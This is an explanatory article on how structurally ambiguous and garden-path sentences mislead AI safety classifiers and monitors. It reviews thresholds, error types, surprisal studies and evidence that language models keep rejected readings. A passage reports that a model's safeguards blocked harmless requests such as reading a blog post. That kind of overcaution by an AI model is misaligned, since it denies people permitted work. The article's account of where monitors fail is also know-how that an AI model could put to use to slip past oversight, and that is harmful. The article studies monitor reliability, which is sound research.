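# Structurally ambiguous text and the reliability of AI monitors and classifiers

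## What structural ambiguity is and why it matters to a classifier

A string of words is structurally ambiguous when it has more than one grammatical structure, and so more than one meaning. The textbook example is "I saw the man with the telescope", which can mean that I looked through a telescope or that the man was carrying one. The words have the same senses in both cases, but "with the telescope" attaches to the verb "saw" in the first and to "the man" in the second. Linguists also call this syntactic ambiguity, and they call each possible meaning a reading.

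Structural ambiguity matters to AI safety because companies now pass much of the text that AI systems receive and produce through classifiers, models that assign a text to a category such as safe or unsafe. A classifier or language model that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions is called a monitor. A classifier usually assigns each text to one category, but an ambiguous text has several meanings, which may belong in different categories. Some sentences also seem to mean one thing until a late word shows that they mean another, and a classifier may classify them by their beginning.

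### Kinds of ambiguity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) uses "ambiguous" more narrowly than everyday speech, which applies it to almost anything unclear. "Bat" and "duck" are ambiguous words because each has unrelated meanings under one spelling. "Superfluous hair remover" is a structurally ambiguous phrase because it can mean a remover of superfluous hair or a hair remover that nobody needs. Connectives can also make structure ambiguous. English lacks the brackets that logic uses to show how "and" and "or" group in a sentence like "He got drunk and fired or divorced." In speech, rhythm and stress can rule out some readings, but a text classifier has only the written words.

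Negation can make a sentence ambiguous in a way that changes how a classifier should label it. Suppose a hotel chain runs a classifier over its reviews to find complaints, and a reviewer writes "We did not choose the Grand because of its breakfast." This is a complaint if it means that the breakfast put them off and they stayed elsewhere, but not if it means that they chose the Grand for some other reason.

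Vagueness is different from ambiguity. A vague word such as "bald" has borderline cases, people who are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. Kennedy's *Ambiguity and vagueness* describes ambiguity as uncertainty about how one level of representation maps onto another, and vagueness as uncertainty about what particular terms mean. If a guest calls the room "smallish", the hotel can handle this by deciding how much grumbling counts as a complaint. That doesn't help with the breakfast sentence, because each of its two readings may be a clear case, one a complaint and the other not.

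A text can leave a detail open without being ambiguous. "I am going to visit one of my sisters" has one meaning, whichever sister the speaker visits. Disguised spelling, such as "h0tel" for "hotel", hides a word until software restores the usual spelling. Such software doesn't help with a structurally ambiguous sentence, because its words are already in their normal form.

The telescope sentence is still ambiguous at its full stop. This is lasting ambiguity, and only knowledge from outside the sentence can settle it. In other sentences the ambiguity is temporary. "The old man the boat" looks at first like a broken sentence about an old man. It is in fact a complete sentence about old people who crew a boat, with "man" as its verb. Sentences of this type, whose opening favours a reading that a later word rules out, are garden-path sentences, after the expression "to lead someone up the garden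 path". The word at which only one reading remains possible is the disambiguating word. (The boat sentence is an awkward specimen here. It could have continued "The old man the boat carried was asleep", so strictly only the full stop settles it.)

A cleaner example is the hotel review "We regretted our stay at the Grand was so short." It reads as a complaint up to "Grand", but the word "was" shows that the guests regretted only how short their stay was, which is praise.

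Researchers do not entirely agree on which sentences count as structurally ambiguous. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) treats "saw the child with a bag" as unambiguous, because nobody sees by means of a bag. *Trick or Neat* (2025), which also tests language models on ambiguous sentences, treats a similar case with a dress as ambiguous, because the unlikely reading becomes possible in a story where someone mistakes a telescope for a dress. The second position fits the definition above better. It also suits the study of classifiers, which process text from all kinds of contexts, including some where an unlikely reading is correct.

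Much of this ambiguity arises by accident. Headline writers drop articles and forms of "to be", the small words that would otherwise mark the structure. The resulting ambiguous headlines are common enough to have a name, crash blossoms, from "Violinist linked to JAL crash blossoms", which meant that the violinist's career was blossoming. In 2021 the BBC announced that St John Ambulance would "teach teens to help stab victims". The story was about first aid, but if "stab" is read as a verb, the same words describe something any safety classifier ought to flag. A classifier that handles ordinary text will encounter such sentences even when nobody is trying to confuse it.

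### How the readings multiply

A structurally ambiguous sentence has at least two readings. In *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity* (1982), Kenneth Church and Ramesh Patil, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that certain very natural English sentences may have hundreds of grammatical structures, perhaps thousands. The parser they worked with, a program that finds these structures, returned far more than a human reader would notice.

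Prepositional phrases, such as "on the hill" or "with a telescope", show how this comes about. Each can attach to an earlier verb or noun, provided that attachments do not cross. In "I saw the man on the hill", the phrase can attach to "saw" or "man", which gives 2 structures. A second phrase gives "I saw the man on the hill with a telescope". If "on the hill" attaches to "man", then "with a telescope" can attach to "saw", "man" or "hill". If "on the hill" attaches to "saw", then "with a telescope" can attach only to "saw" or "hill", because attaching it to "man" would cross the first attachment. That makes 5 structures in total. Counting the same way gives 14 structures for three phrases and 42 for four.

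These are the Catalan numbers, a series that counts, among other things, the ways to put brackets around a row of items. Church and Patil give the formula

$$\mathrm{Cat}_n = \binom{2n}{n} - \binom{2n}{n-1}$$

and a verb with an object and $k$ prepositional phrases has $\mathrm{Cat}_{k+1}$ structures. For one phrase, $n = 2$ and the formula gives $6 - 4 = 2$. For two phrases it gives $20 - 15 = 5$, and for three, $70 - 56 = 14$. The sentence in their subtitle, "Put the block in the box on the table", lags one phrase behind, with two readings for two phrases and five for three, because "put" requires a phrase that tells where and so uses one up. They checked the theory against their parser with sentences of the form "It was the number of products of products of products", and the parser found exactly the predicted number of structures each time, up to 4,862 for nine phrases.

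Independent ambiguities in one sentence multiply. "The man on the hill saw the boy with a telescope yesterday in the morning" has one structure for its subject, two for the telescope and three for the time expressions, so six in all. The counts for different senses of a word add instead, because each sense has its own set of structures. In Church and Patil's example "to total with products near profits", "total" allows five structures as a noun and two as a verb, for a sum of seven.

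Most of this ambiguity is harmless to a classifier. The sentence is innocent whether the telescope belongs to the man or to the hill, so all 5 structures deserve the same verdict. Church and Patil remark that such constructions are hard for parsing programs but apparently not for people. The number of structures is therefore a poor guide to how often a classifier will go wrong. The risk comes from the much smaller group of sentences with at least two readings that call for different verdicts.

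### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which an application sends every prompt and the model's response to a safety classifier, which labels the pair safe or unsafe, and the application then passes or blocks it. There is no agreed formal definition of safety for language models, so in practice "unsafe" means whatever the deployed classifier flags. Calling a verdict wrong requires a standard outside the classifier, and the paper uses the written policy of the company that runs the application. Even this standard is hard to apply to an ambiguous text, because the policy concerns what a text means and somebody has to decide which meaning to judge.

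AI companies also monitor the AI systems that they build and use internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers internal use and public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models in both settings, including every internal use that involves tools.

Behind the verdict there is usually a number. The classifier computes a score for the text, and a fixed threshold turns the score into a decision. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, state the rule for a monitor that receives a new score $s_k$ at each step of a growing text, where a low score means that the text is probably unsafe:

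$$\Phi_t = \mathbf{1}\{\exists k,\ 1 \le k \le t : s_k < \lambda\}$$

The alarm $\Phi_t$ is on at step $t$ if any score so far has fallen below the threshold $\lambda$. For a finished text with a single score, this means flagging the text if its score is below $\lambda$. Many other systems score danger instead of safety and flag high scores. An alarm may stop the text, trigger a stronger classifier or refer the case to a person.

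A classifier can err by flagging a safe text, which is a false alarm, or by passing an unsafe one, which is a miss. If the hotel's classifier scores the probability that a guest was content and flags everything below 0.5, a happy review that scores 0.4 is a false alarm and a complaint that scores 0.6 is a miss. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would catch that complaint but cause more false alarms.

A cautious threshold can block harmless requests when a classifier's score responds to the wrong feature of a text. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within a day security researchers were complaining about its safeguards, according to InternetUA's *Блокує безпечні промпти. Кіберфахівці оцінили роботу ШІ-моделі Fable від Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by TechCrunch. One researcher said the safeguards rejected even a request to read a blog post. Another,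 Matt Suiche, said the filters reacted to keywords and so treated a request for secure code as cybersecurity work, though he thought it right to start strict and loosen the rules later. These false alarms illustrate the problem, although grammar played no part in them.

Schirmer and colleagues choose the threshold from labelled examples. For false alarms, the simpler of their two methods takes the largest $\lambda$ for which

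$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the share of safe examples that the monitor would flag, and $\epsilon$ is the false alarm rate that the operator will accept. With 99 safe examples and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag at most four of them. The guarantee assumes that the examples come from the same distribution as the later traffic, and it holds on average. That leaves room for a group of texts on which the monitor always fails. Suppose one happy review in a hundred opens like a complaint, as "We regretted our stay at the Grand was so short" does, and the classifier flags every one of them. They add a single percentage point to the false alarm rate, and the monitor can meet its 5% limit while being wrong about all of them.

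Changing the threshold can't correct a poor score. In experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, a classifier trained to score partial text, using data similar to the test data, caught nearly all the unsafe texts. Llama Guard, Meta's general safety classifier, caught fewer than 80% on a different set of conversations, although the researchers set its threshold by the same procedure. If a score rests on the wrong reading of a sentence, moving the threshold only changes which other texts get the same label as that sentence.

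### Three routes to a wrong verdict

The risk with lasting ambiguity is that the classifier settles on one of several readings. A classifier that sees only the sentence "We did not choose the Grand because of its breakfast" gives it the same score whichever guest wrote it. If two guests meant different things by it, one of them will receive the wrong verdict, however good the classifier is. Only context, such as a booking record or the rest of the review, can separate the two cases.

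*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) reports that language models often answer an ambiguous request with a single response, which commits them to one interpretation without mentioning the others. With attachment ambiguity, those interpretations may contradict each other. The paper's finding is about models that answer users, but a classifier with two possible outputs has even less room to indicate a second reading.

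Models may well hold information about whether a sentence is ambiguous even when they can't report it. *Trick or Neat* reports that most models struggle to identify ambiguous sentences when asked, and that some tend to answer yes whatever the sentence. Yet linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states, could reliably tell ambiguous sentences from others. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* offers similar evidence. On a set of 5,712 Chinese sentences, models from the Gemma and Qwen families showed more uncertainty in what they generated after ambiguous sentences than after unambiguous ones. The same paper includes a case study of their bias towards the dominant reading. This bias causes few errors on average, since the dominant reading is usually the intended one, but those errors affect the writers who meant the other reading.

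**An early impression can outlast its correction.** Here the ambiguity is temporary, and the classifier has the whole text, including the disambiguating word. The words of "We regretted our stay at the Grand was so short" are enough to determine the correct verdict, so a wrong one is avoidable. A classifier could still get it wrong if the complaint suggested by the first seven words still affects the final score. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, found a mechanism that would allow this. The internal states that a language model computes before the disambiguating word stay in its context unchanged, and the model uses them when it processes later text.

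Some classifiers score a text while it is still being written, so they may score a sentence before the word that resolves its ambiguity appears. After "We regretted our stay at the Grand", a low score is reasonable, since most sentences that begin this way are complaints. Under Schirmer and colleagues' rule, that one low score raises the alarm, and no later score can withdraw it. Waiting for the end of the sentence would prevent this error, but it would not help a classifier that gives too much weight to the beginning even after reading the whole sentence.

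## How language models read temporarily ambiguous sentences

Many monitors are themselves language models, so their errors on garden-path sentences depend partly on how language models process such sentences. Psychologists have used these sentences since the 1970s to study how people read, so researchers can compare models with human readers. Some experiments measure the probability a model assigns to the disambiguating word, while others ask the model a question about the finished sentence. The answers matter more for monitoring, because a model can assign the disambiguating word a fairly high probability and still answer the question wrongly.

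### Three constructions

*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) uses three constructions common to most experiments in this field. Each ambiguous sentence has an unambiguous version that differs only by a comma or a word or two. In all three examples, the disambiguating word is "remained".

| Construction | Ambiguous sentence | Unambiguous twin |
|---|---|---|
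| Object or subject | When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm. | When the girl attacked, the lamb remained calm. |
| Object or clause | The girl found the lamb remained calm. | The girl found that the lamb remained calm. |
| Main verb or reduced relative | The girl fed the lamb remained calm. | The girl who was fed the lamb remained calm. |

In the object-or-subject sentence, "the lamb" looks like the thing the girl attacked, but it is the subject of "remained". In the object-or-clause sentence, "the lamb" looks like the thing she found, but it begins a clause that states what she found out. The hotel review "We regretted our stay at the Grand was so short" has this structure. The last construction is the hardest for people. The girl seems to be feeding a lamb, but "fed the lamb" is a relative clause with "who was" left out, which linguists call a reduced relative, and it means that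 someone served lamb to her.

### Surprisal and the garden-path effect

The usual measure of how unexpected a word is for a model is its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word before seeing it:

$$\mathrm{surprisal}(w_t) = -\log_2 p(w_t \mid w_1 \dots w_{t-1})$$

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has about 10 bits. Surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, holds that the effort of reading a word grows in proportion to its surprisal. The theory does well on ordinary prose, where surprisal from language models predicts how long people spend on each word.

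The garden-path effect is the difference between an ambiguous sentence and its unambiguous twin, measured at the same word:

$$\text{effect} = \mathrm{cost}(\text{remained} \mid \text{ambiguous}) - \mathrm{cost}(\text{remained} \mid \text{twin})$$

Researchers measure the difficulty in milliseconds of reading time for people and in bits of surprisal for models. The subtraction matters because "remained" may be slow to read or hard to predict for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. Researchers often include the next two words, since a reader's delay tends to continue onto them.

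In a 2024 study by Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues, 2,000 participants pressed a key to reveal each word of a sentence. According to Timkey and colleagues, participants took over 300 milliseconds longer on the three critical words of a reduced relative than on the same words in an unambiguous version of the sentence. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, gave those words about 4 bits more surprisal in the ambiguous version. On ordinary sentences, each extra bit of GPT-2 surprisal was associated with about 2 milliseconds of extra reading time. GPT-2 surprisal therefore predicts a slowdown of about 8 milliseconds (4 × 2), but the measured slowdown was nearly forty times as large.

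The size of the gap depends on the construction and the method. *Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects* (2026) reports that people reading object-or-subject sentences slowed by 34 milliseconds when the disambiguating word came mid-sentence and by 76 when it came last. The slowdowns predicted from a language model were 6 and 8 milliseconds. GPT-2 surprisal also wrongly predicts that object-or-subject sentences are the most difficult. People slow down most on reduced relatives, less on object-or-subject sentences and least on object-or-clause sentences. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (Zhou, Stanojević and Hale, 2026) treats this ranking as one of the main facts a theory must explain.

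Models thus react to the disambiguating word in the right direction, but weakly. The weak reaction could be good for monitors, because if a model already gave weight to the correct reading, the word would not be very surprising and there would be little to correct.

### Do models keep more readings open than people?

Timkey and colleagues tested this explanation. They use the term "parse multiplicity" for the number of grammatical structures a reader can hold in mind at once. A reader who holds only one structure for "The girl fed the lamb" will probably pick the one in which the girl does the feeding, and then "remained" makes no sense. A reader who holds many structures is more likely to have the correct one. If models hold many structures and people hold few, models should be less surprised by "remained".

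Nobody can set this number directly in GPT-2, because it was never designed to represent grammatical structure explicitly. The researchers used recurrent neural network grammars instead, models that predict the next word and the structure of the sentence together. Such a model predicts the next word separately under each structure $s$, and the overall probability is the weighted average

$$p(w_{t+1} \mid w_{1:t}) = \sum_{s \in S} p(w_{t+1} \mid s, w_{1:t})\; p(s \mid w_{1:t})$$

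The full set $S$ is far too large to compute, as Church and Patil's counts illustrate. A search procedure therefore keeps only the $k$ most probable structures after each word. The researchers varied $k$ from 1 to 1,000 in 20 trained models and converted the resulting surprisals into milliseconds, using the relation between surprisal and reading time on ordinary sentences.

They also built two extreme cases. In one, they removed every structure compatible with the correct reading, so the model could base its predictions only on the wrong reading. In the other, they kept at least one correct structure present at all times.

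Keeping fewer structures produced larger garden-path effects, with a peak at between 2 and 10 structures. (At $k = 1$ the structures were so poor that the twin sentences became nearly as surprising as the ambiguous ones, which shrank the difference.) But every predicted effect was far smaller than the human one, even when the model had only the wrong reading. Models that kept more structures also predicted reading times on ordinary sentences better, which is further evidence against the explanation that human readers keep only a few.

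The case with only the wrong reading is the most informative for monitors. On that reading "remained" is ungrammatical and should have a very low probability, but the models gave it too much. Having the right reading available therefore can't be the only reason they overestimate the word's probability. However, the experiment used grammar-based models trained on at most 100 million words, and large language models may behave differently.

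Timkey and colleagues conclude that human readers probably don't only predict words but also reanalyze the sentence, going back to rebuild its structure. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, dispute that weak surprisal in existing models shows that surprisal theory fails. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on garden-path sentences so that its surprisals would match human reading times, and tested it on sentences with different critical words. Depending on the construction, the smallest GPT-2 captured 7% to 19% of the human slowdown on the word after the disambiguating one before this training, and 73% to 83% afterwards.

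The effect of the training carried over from one sentence type to another. A model trained only on reduced relatives predicted a slowdown of 51.5 milliseconds on object-or-clause sentences, up from 9.6. But the method could not fit every kind of human reading difficulty. When the researchers applied it to a slowdown that most theories attribute to memory, the best model captured only 22% of it.

A language model's surprisal can therefore match or nearly match a person's surprise, and existing models have weak surprisal because of how developers train them. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that if researchers may choose any training they like, perhaps no result could refute surprisal theory. They measured reading times, general prediction and grammatical knowledge, but not whether the model with higher surprisal understood the sentences any better, which is the more important limit for monitors.

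### Features for both readings

Evidence from inside ordinary language models suggests that they do represent more than one reading. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied Pythia-70m, a small open model with 70 million parameters, and checked their results on the larger Gemma-2-2b from Google. They stopped each sentence just before its disambiguating word, as in "After the politician signed the bill". If the model continues with a comma, the politician signed the bill. If it continues with "was", the bill is the subject of a new clause. The difference

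$$m = p(\text{wrong reading's continuation}) - p(\text{correct reading's continuation})$$

shows which reading the model favours.

To find out what determines $m$, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero on any given text. A feature matters if setting it to zero would change $m$ a lot. Testing every feature takes too long, so the researchers estimated the change by multiplying the feature's activation $a$ by the slope $\partial m / \partial a$, averaged over several values of $a$. They labelled the important features by hand, 65 for object-or-subject sentences and 155 for object-or-clause sentences. In the early layers, most features respond to single words such as "the". In later layers, some detect subjects, objects or the ends of subordinate clauses, which distinguish the two readings.

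Pythia normally favours the wrong reading of object-or-subject fragments. Hanna and Mueller made it favour the correct one by switching the subject-detector features on and the object-detector features off at the last noun, and adjusting the clause-end detectors to match. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

On the unaltered fragments, more than half of the relevant features for each reading were active at the same time. Small classifiers trained to recover grammatical relations from the model's internal states also gave both readings some probability.

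The features that Hanna and Mueller labelled did not reproduce the model's behaviour by themselves, so they are only part of the mechanism. Hanna and Mueller left reduced relatives out of this analysis because the model gave little probability to either test continuation. They add that representing two readings is different from recognising that they compete, which fits the gap that *Trick or Neat* found between models' internal states and their answers.

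### What models answer about the finished sentence

Comprehension tests come closer to what a monitor does, because the model has the whole sentence and must commit to an answer. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, gave people and models sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" and asked "Did the man hunt the deer?", counting "no" as correct. People answered simple questions, such as whether the deer ran into the woods, correctly 95.4% of the time. They answered questions like the one about hunting correctly 37.0% of the time, averaged over garden-path sentences and versions with the clauses reordered. The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 78%.

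People saw each word for less than half a second and could not look back, but the models had access to the full text, so these limits cannot explain the models' errors. Like people, the models did worse when the noun was a plausible object of the verb, as a deer is for "hunted", than when it was an implausible one such as "the child".

The researchers acknowledge that the scoring is open to challenge. The sentence doesn't say what the man was hunting, so the strict answer is "not necessarily", but a reader who says "yes" may have parsed it correctly and then made a reasonable guess. A paraphrasing task in the same study avoids much of this problem by having models split each sentence in two, as in "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Almost all models did this correctly more than 90% of the time when the clauses were reordered. All of them did worse on the garden-path versions,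 so word order causes some of the errors.

A follow-up, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025), extended the questions to seven difficult structures and 31 models. Four of the structures were garden paths: the three above and a type in which a word can be read as a noun or a verb, as in "The complex houses married soldiers", which resembles "The old man the boat". OpenAI's GPT-5, at low reasoning effort, answered 46.8% of the garden-path questions correctly and 93.7% of the questions about other difficult structures, such as clauses nested inside clauses.

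That comparison overstates the effect of ambiguity. A fairer one uses the scores for the matching unambiguous sentences, which the study also reports. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and the last column shows the gain from raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high.

| Construction | People, ambiguous | GPT-5 low effort, ambiguous | GPT-5 low effort, twin | GPT-5 high effort, ambiguous |
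|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object or subject | 13 | 32 | 27 | 87 |
| Object or clause | 30 | 45 | 53 | 92 |
| Noun or verb | 19 | 45 | 80 | 81 |
| Main verb or reduced relative | 42 | 65 | 98 | 94 |

On object-or-subject sentences, GPT-5 did slightly worse on the unambiguous twins, so ambiguity explains none of its failures there. The model was probably inferring that a man who hunts near a deer is hunting the deer. The object-or-clause questions have a similar weakness. For "The policeman saw the lights were off", the answer marked correct is that the policeman did not see the lights, which many careful readers would dispute. The clearest evidence that ambiguity causes errors comes from the other two constructions, where it lowered GPT-5's score by 35 and 33 points. Averaged over all four constructions, GPT-5 scored about 65% on the twins, so ambiguity accounts for roughly 18 points of its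 shortfall on the ambiguous sentences.

High effort removed most of the errors. In the earlier study, prompting models to reason step by step had made no significant difference, so the gain seems to require an already strong model. Results from the smaller models support this. Qwen-0.6B, an open model with 0.6 billion parameters, lost 28 to 51 points on the four garden-path structures when the researchers switched on its reasoning. Qwen-32B gained 44 points on object-or-clause sentences but nothing on object-or-subject ones.

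GPT-5 is more than a year old, and the study tested none of Anthropic's models. GPT-5's high-effort scores are probably the better guide to what a current leading model can do with time to reason. Its low-effort scores and those of the small models may be closer to how many monitors would perform, since a company that checks every message has good reason to choose a cheap, fast model.

Reasoning models also appear to spend more effort on these sentences without being told to. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the reasoning text that DeepSeek-R1 writes before it answers, found that this text was slightly but significantly longer for garden-path sentences than for their unambiguous counterparts. It was also longer where people made more errors. The study warns against concluding that the model processes the sentences as people do, and length alone does not show that the extra text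 resolved the ambiguity.

### Why low surprise does not guarantee a correct reading

It is tempting to assume that a model which takes the disambiguating word in its stride has understood the sentence. A small calculation shows why this can fail. Suppose that after "We regretted our stay at the Grand", a model gives 90% to the reading in which the guests regretted the stay and 10% to the reading in which a clause is under way. Under the clause reading, "was" has a probability of 0.3. Under the other reading it is ungrammatical, and the model gives it 0.001. The overall probability of "was" is then

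$$0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.0309$$

which is a surprisal of 5.0 bits. By Bayes' rule, the clause reading now has a probability of 0.03 / 0.0309, or 97%. The model has recovered almost completely.

Now suppose the model is more tolerant of bad grammar and gives "was" a probability of 0.02 under the wrong reading. The overall probability of "was" rises to 0.048 and its surprisal falls to 4.4 bits. But the probability of the clause reading, which is the correct one, is now only 0.03 / 0.048, or 63%, because "was" is weaker evidence against the wrong reading. These numbers are invented, but Timkey and colleagues found this kind of tolerance in their models when only the wrong reading was available.

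Zhou and colleagues use a formula that separates the two quantities. If $Y$ stands for the structure of the sentence, then

$$-\log p(w_t \mid w_{<t}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Y \mid w_{\le t}) \,\|\, p(Y \mid w_{<t})\big) + \mathbb{E}_{p(Y \mid w_{\le t})}\big[-\log p(w_t \mid Y, w_{<t})\big]$$

The first term measures how far the word shifts the probabilities of the structures. The second measures the surprise that remains after the shift. In the example, when the model becomes more tolerant, the shift falls from 3.0 bits to 1.2 and the remaining surprise rises from 2.0 bits to 3.2. Total surprisal falls only from 5.0 bits to 4.4, although the shift has more than halved.

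Zhou and colleagues also built a parser that measures only the shift, using a family of metrics that includes the first term. Its predictions reproduced the human ranking of the three constructions, which surprisal did not. However, they underestimated the human slowdown and were no better than the alternatives at identifying the hardest sentences within a construction.

This calculation assumes that the model uses its updated reading when it answers, but Hanna and Mueller's results give reason to doubt that. They asked Gemma-2-2b yes-or-no questions about complete garden-path sentences. It answered 83% correctly for object-or-clause sentences and 71% for object-or-subject ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The features behind these answers had 0% overlap with those behind its next-word predictions for object-or-clause sentences, and 0.2% for object-or-subject ones. Switching the subject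 and object detectors on or off, which had reversed the model's predictions, barely changed its answers.

Many of the features that drove the answers had nothing to do with grammar. Some made "yes" a more likely answer and were most active on phrases of agreement such as "Of course". Hanna and Mueller conclude that the model neither repaired its first analysis nor built a new one. Ding found that the internal states behind a reading remain in the context after it has lost most of its probability, so that reading may still matter.

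Gemma-2-2b is a small model, and a model that reasons at length before answering may well use grammar differently. But a monitor also answers a question about a finished text when it gives a verdict. If that verdict depends on features like these, the monitor could predict every word of "We regretted our stay at the Grand was so short" quite well and still label the review a complaint.

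## Why a rejected reading can keep its influence

A language model can react correctly to a disambiguating word yet keep using the reading that the word ruled out. The way most language models store text makes this possible.

### One sentence, token by token

Most current language models are causal, meaning that they compute the internal state of each token (a word or piece of a word) from only that token and earlier ones. Later tokens draw on these states through attention, which compares the current token with every earlier one and takes in more from those that match it better. The model keeps each computed state in memory and never changes it.

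In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the words up to "hunted" don't determine whether an object will follow. The model computes the states of "the deer" only from "While the man hunted the deer". Those states are identical in "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", where the man does hunt the deer, because that sentence begins with the same six words.

The next word, "ran", shows that the deer is the subject of a new clause. The states for "ran" and "into the woods" can encode this, because the model has access to "the deer" when it computes them. But the model does not revise the states it has already computed for "the deer". At the full stop, the context contains both those earlier states and later ones that can encode the correct reading. The model can use both when it processes any text that follows, and the architecture alone does not determine which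 it will use.

### Measuring the leftover reading

Ding adapted a 2006 experiment in which Roger van Gompel and colleagues showed people a garden-path sentence and asked them to finish another one that began, for example, "While the nurse washed". The rejected reading still affected what participants said next. They gave the verb an object in 33.6% of completions after a garden-path sentence and in 29.1% after the same sentence with a comma.

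Ding tested 24 open models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters. Each model received a first sentence, followed by a fragment that shared no content words with it. The measure was

$$L = \log P(\text{While the nurse washed the baby,}) - \log P(\text{While the nurse washed, the baby})$$

Both strings contain the same words, and a higher $L$ means a stronger preference for "the baby" as the object of "washed".

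Simply comparing the garden-path sentence with its comma version, as the human study did, gives misleading results for models, because they also copy the missing comma. When Ding let models write their own completions, up to 29% of those that followed a garden-path sentence were themselves garden-path sentences without a comma. After the comma version, at most 2.4% were. In seven of eight Llama and Qwen models this habit reversed the human result. Ding therefore used several first sentences:

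| Label | First sentence | Role of "the deer" |
|---|---|---|
| GP | While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Looks like an object, is a subject |
| CUE | While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | Subject |
| NB | While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | Subject, since "slept" takes no object |
| NC | While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. | Subject |
| TB | While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods. | Object |

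The first four enter the formula

$$A = (L_{GP} - L_{NB}) - (L_{CUE} - L_{NC})$$

The two sentences inside each bracket have the same punctuation, so the effect of the comma cancels. Both brackets compare "hunted" with "slept", so the effect of the verb cancels too. The remaining effect, which Ding calls the residue, requires both a missing comma and a verb that can take an object, the combination that creates the wrong reading.

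The residue was positive in all 22 models that took the main test and averaged 0.72 nats, which roughly doubles the odds of an object reading in the next sentence ($e^{0.72} \approx 2.05$). It was 76% as large as the effect of a noun that really is an object, calculated by putting TB in place of GP. On a second set of sentences, which Ding kept aside until the analysis was fixed, the residue was again positive in every model, with a smaller median of 0.36 nats.

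Two further controls narrow down the cause. A model might learn that this writer omits commas after verbs like "hunted", without treating the deer as an object. Ding tested this with "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", because "they" cannot be an object. About two thirds of the residue depended on a noun phrase that could be an object. The second control, "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", contains the string "hunted the deer" but rules out the object reading. Its median residue was only 12% of the original, but it was 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and over half in two Qwen models. In some capable models, then, part of the effect comes from neighbouring words and not from an analysis of the whole sentence.

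The evidence is weaker for object-or-clause sentences, such as "We regretted our stay at the Grand was so short." They left a residue in 19 of 22 models, but it averaged only 0.03 nats. The test was a poor match for them because its fragments have the object-or-subject structure, and even a real object in an object-or-clause sentence shifted the measure by only 0.03 to 0.20 nats.

Garden-path sentences also leave a second trace, which counteracts the first. The higher a model's surprisal at "ran", the better it predicts a similar disambiguation in the next sentence. This effect, which Ding calls adaptation, appears mainly in the model's surprisal at the disambiguating word of a second garden-path sentence, where the two traces nearly cancel on average. The net effect of a rejected reading therefore depends on what one measures afterwards.

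### Where the leftover reading is stored

To locate the residue, Ding used activation patching, which means overwriting some of a model's internal states with states from another input and recording what changes. In nine models, Ding replaced the states of "the deer" in the garden-path sentence with those from the comma version, where the comma already marks the deer as a subject. On average, 37% of the residue remained. When Ding replaced the states of "ran into the woods" instead, about all of it remained (101%).

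The models varied widely around this average. In the two largest, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing "the deer" left 1% of the residue, with a margin of error reaching just above 20%. In Qwen3-8B-Base it left 71%. Replacing the main clause nearly doubled the residue in the two largest models. This fits the account of two opposing traces, because the main clause carries the adaptation, and replacing it leaves the residue unopposed.

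Overwriting states might disrupt the model whatever the new states contain. To test this, Ding inserted states of "the deer" from the same sentence in a different context that kept the object reading. Between 70% and 111% of the residue remained, so most of the loss in the main experiment came from removing the object reading. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B, replacing the states only in the upper half of the network changed nothing, which suggests that the rejected reading influences later text through the lower and middle layers.

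Removing only the rejected reading was harder. A simple classifier could tell from the states, with at least 96% accuracy, whether "the deer" was an object or a subject. But when Ding shifted the states along the direction that separates the two roles, this reduced the residue more than random shifts did in only three of seven models. The information seems to be spread across the state rather than held in a single component that could be deleted.

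The study is limited to English and open models. Ding chose the formula after inspecting results from two models, although the later tests used new sentences and predictions fixed in advance. Some of those predictions failed. For example, adding a preceding sentence meant to strengthen the object reading did not reliably do so, so patching is the main causal evidence.

### Statements that the text itself corrects

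Ding also tested whether plain statements persist after a correction. In a typical item, the model reads "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and then completes "To confirm, the meeting is on". In a control version the first sentence is "The dinner is on Thursday", so "Thursday" appears equally often but nothing corrects it. Compared with this control, the old value gained 0.6 to 2.3 nats in eight of nine models. The ninth, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moved away from it. These figures measure a shift towards the old value, and a model can show that shift and still rank Monday first.

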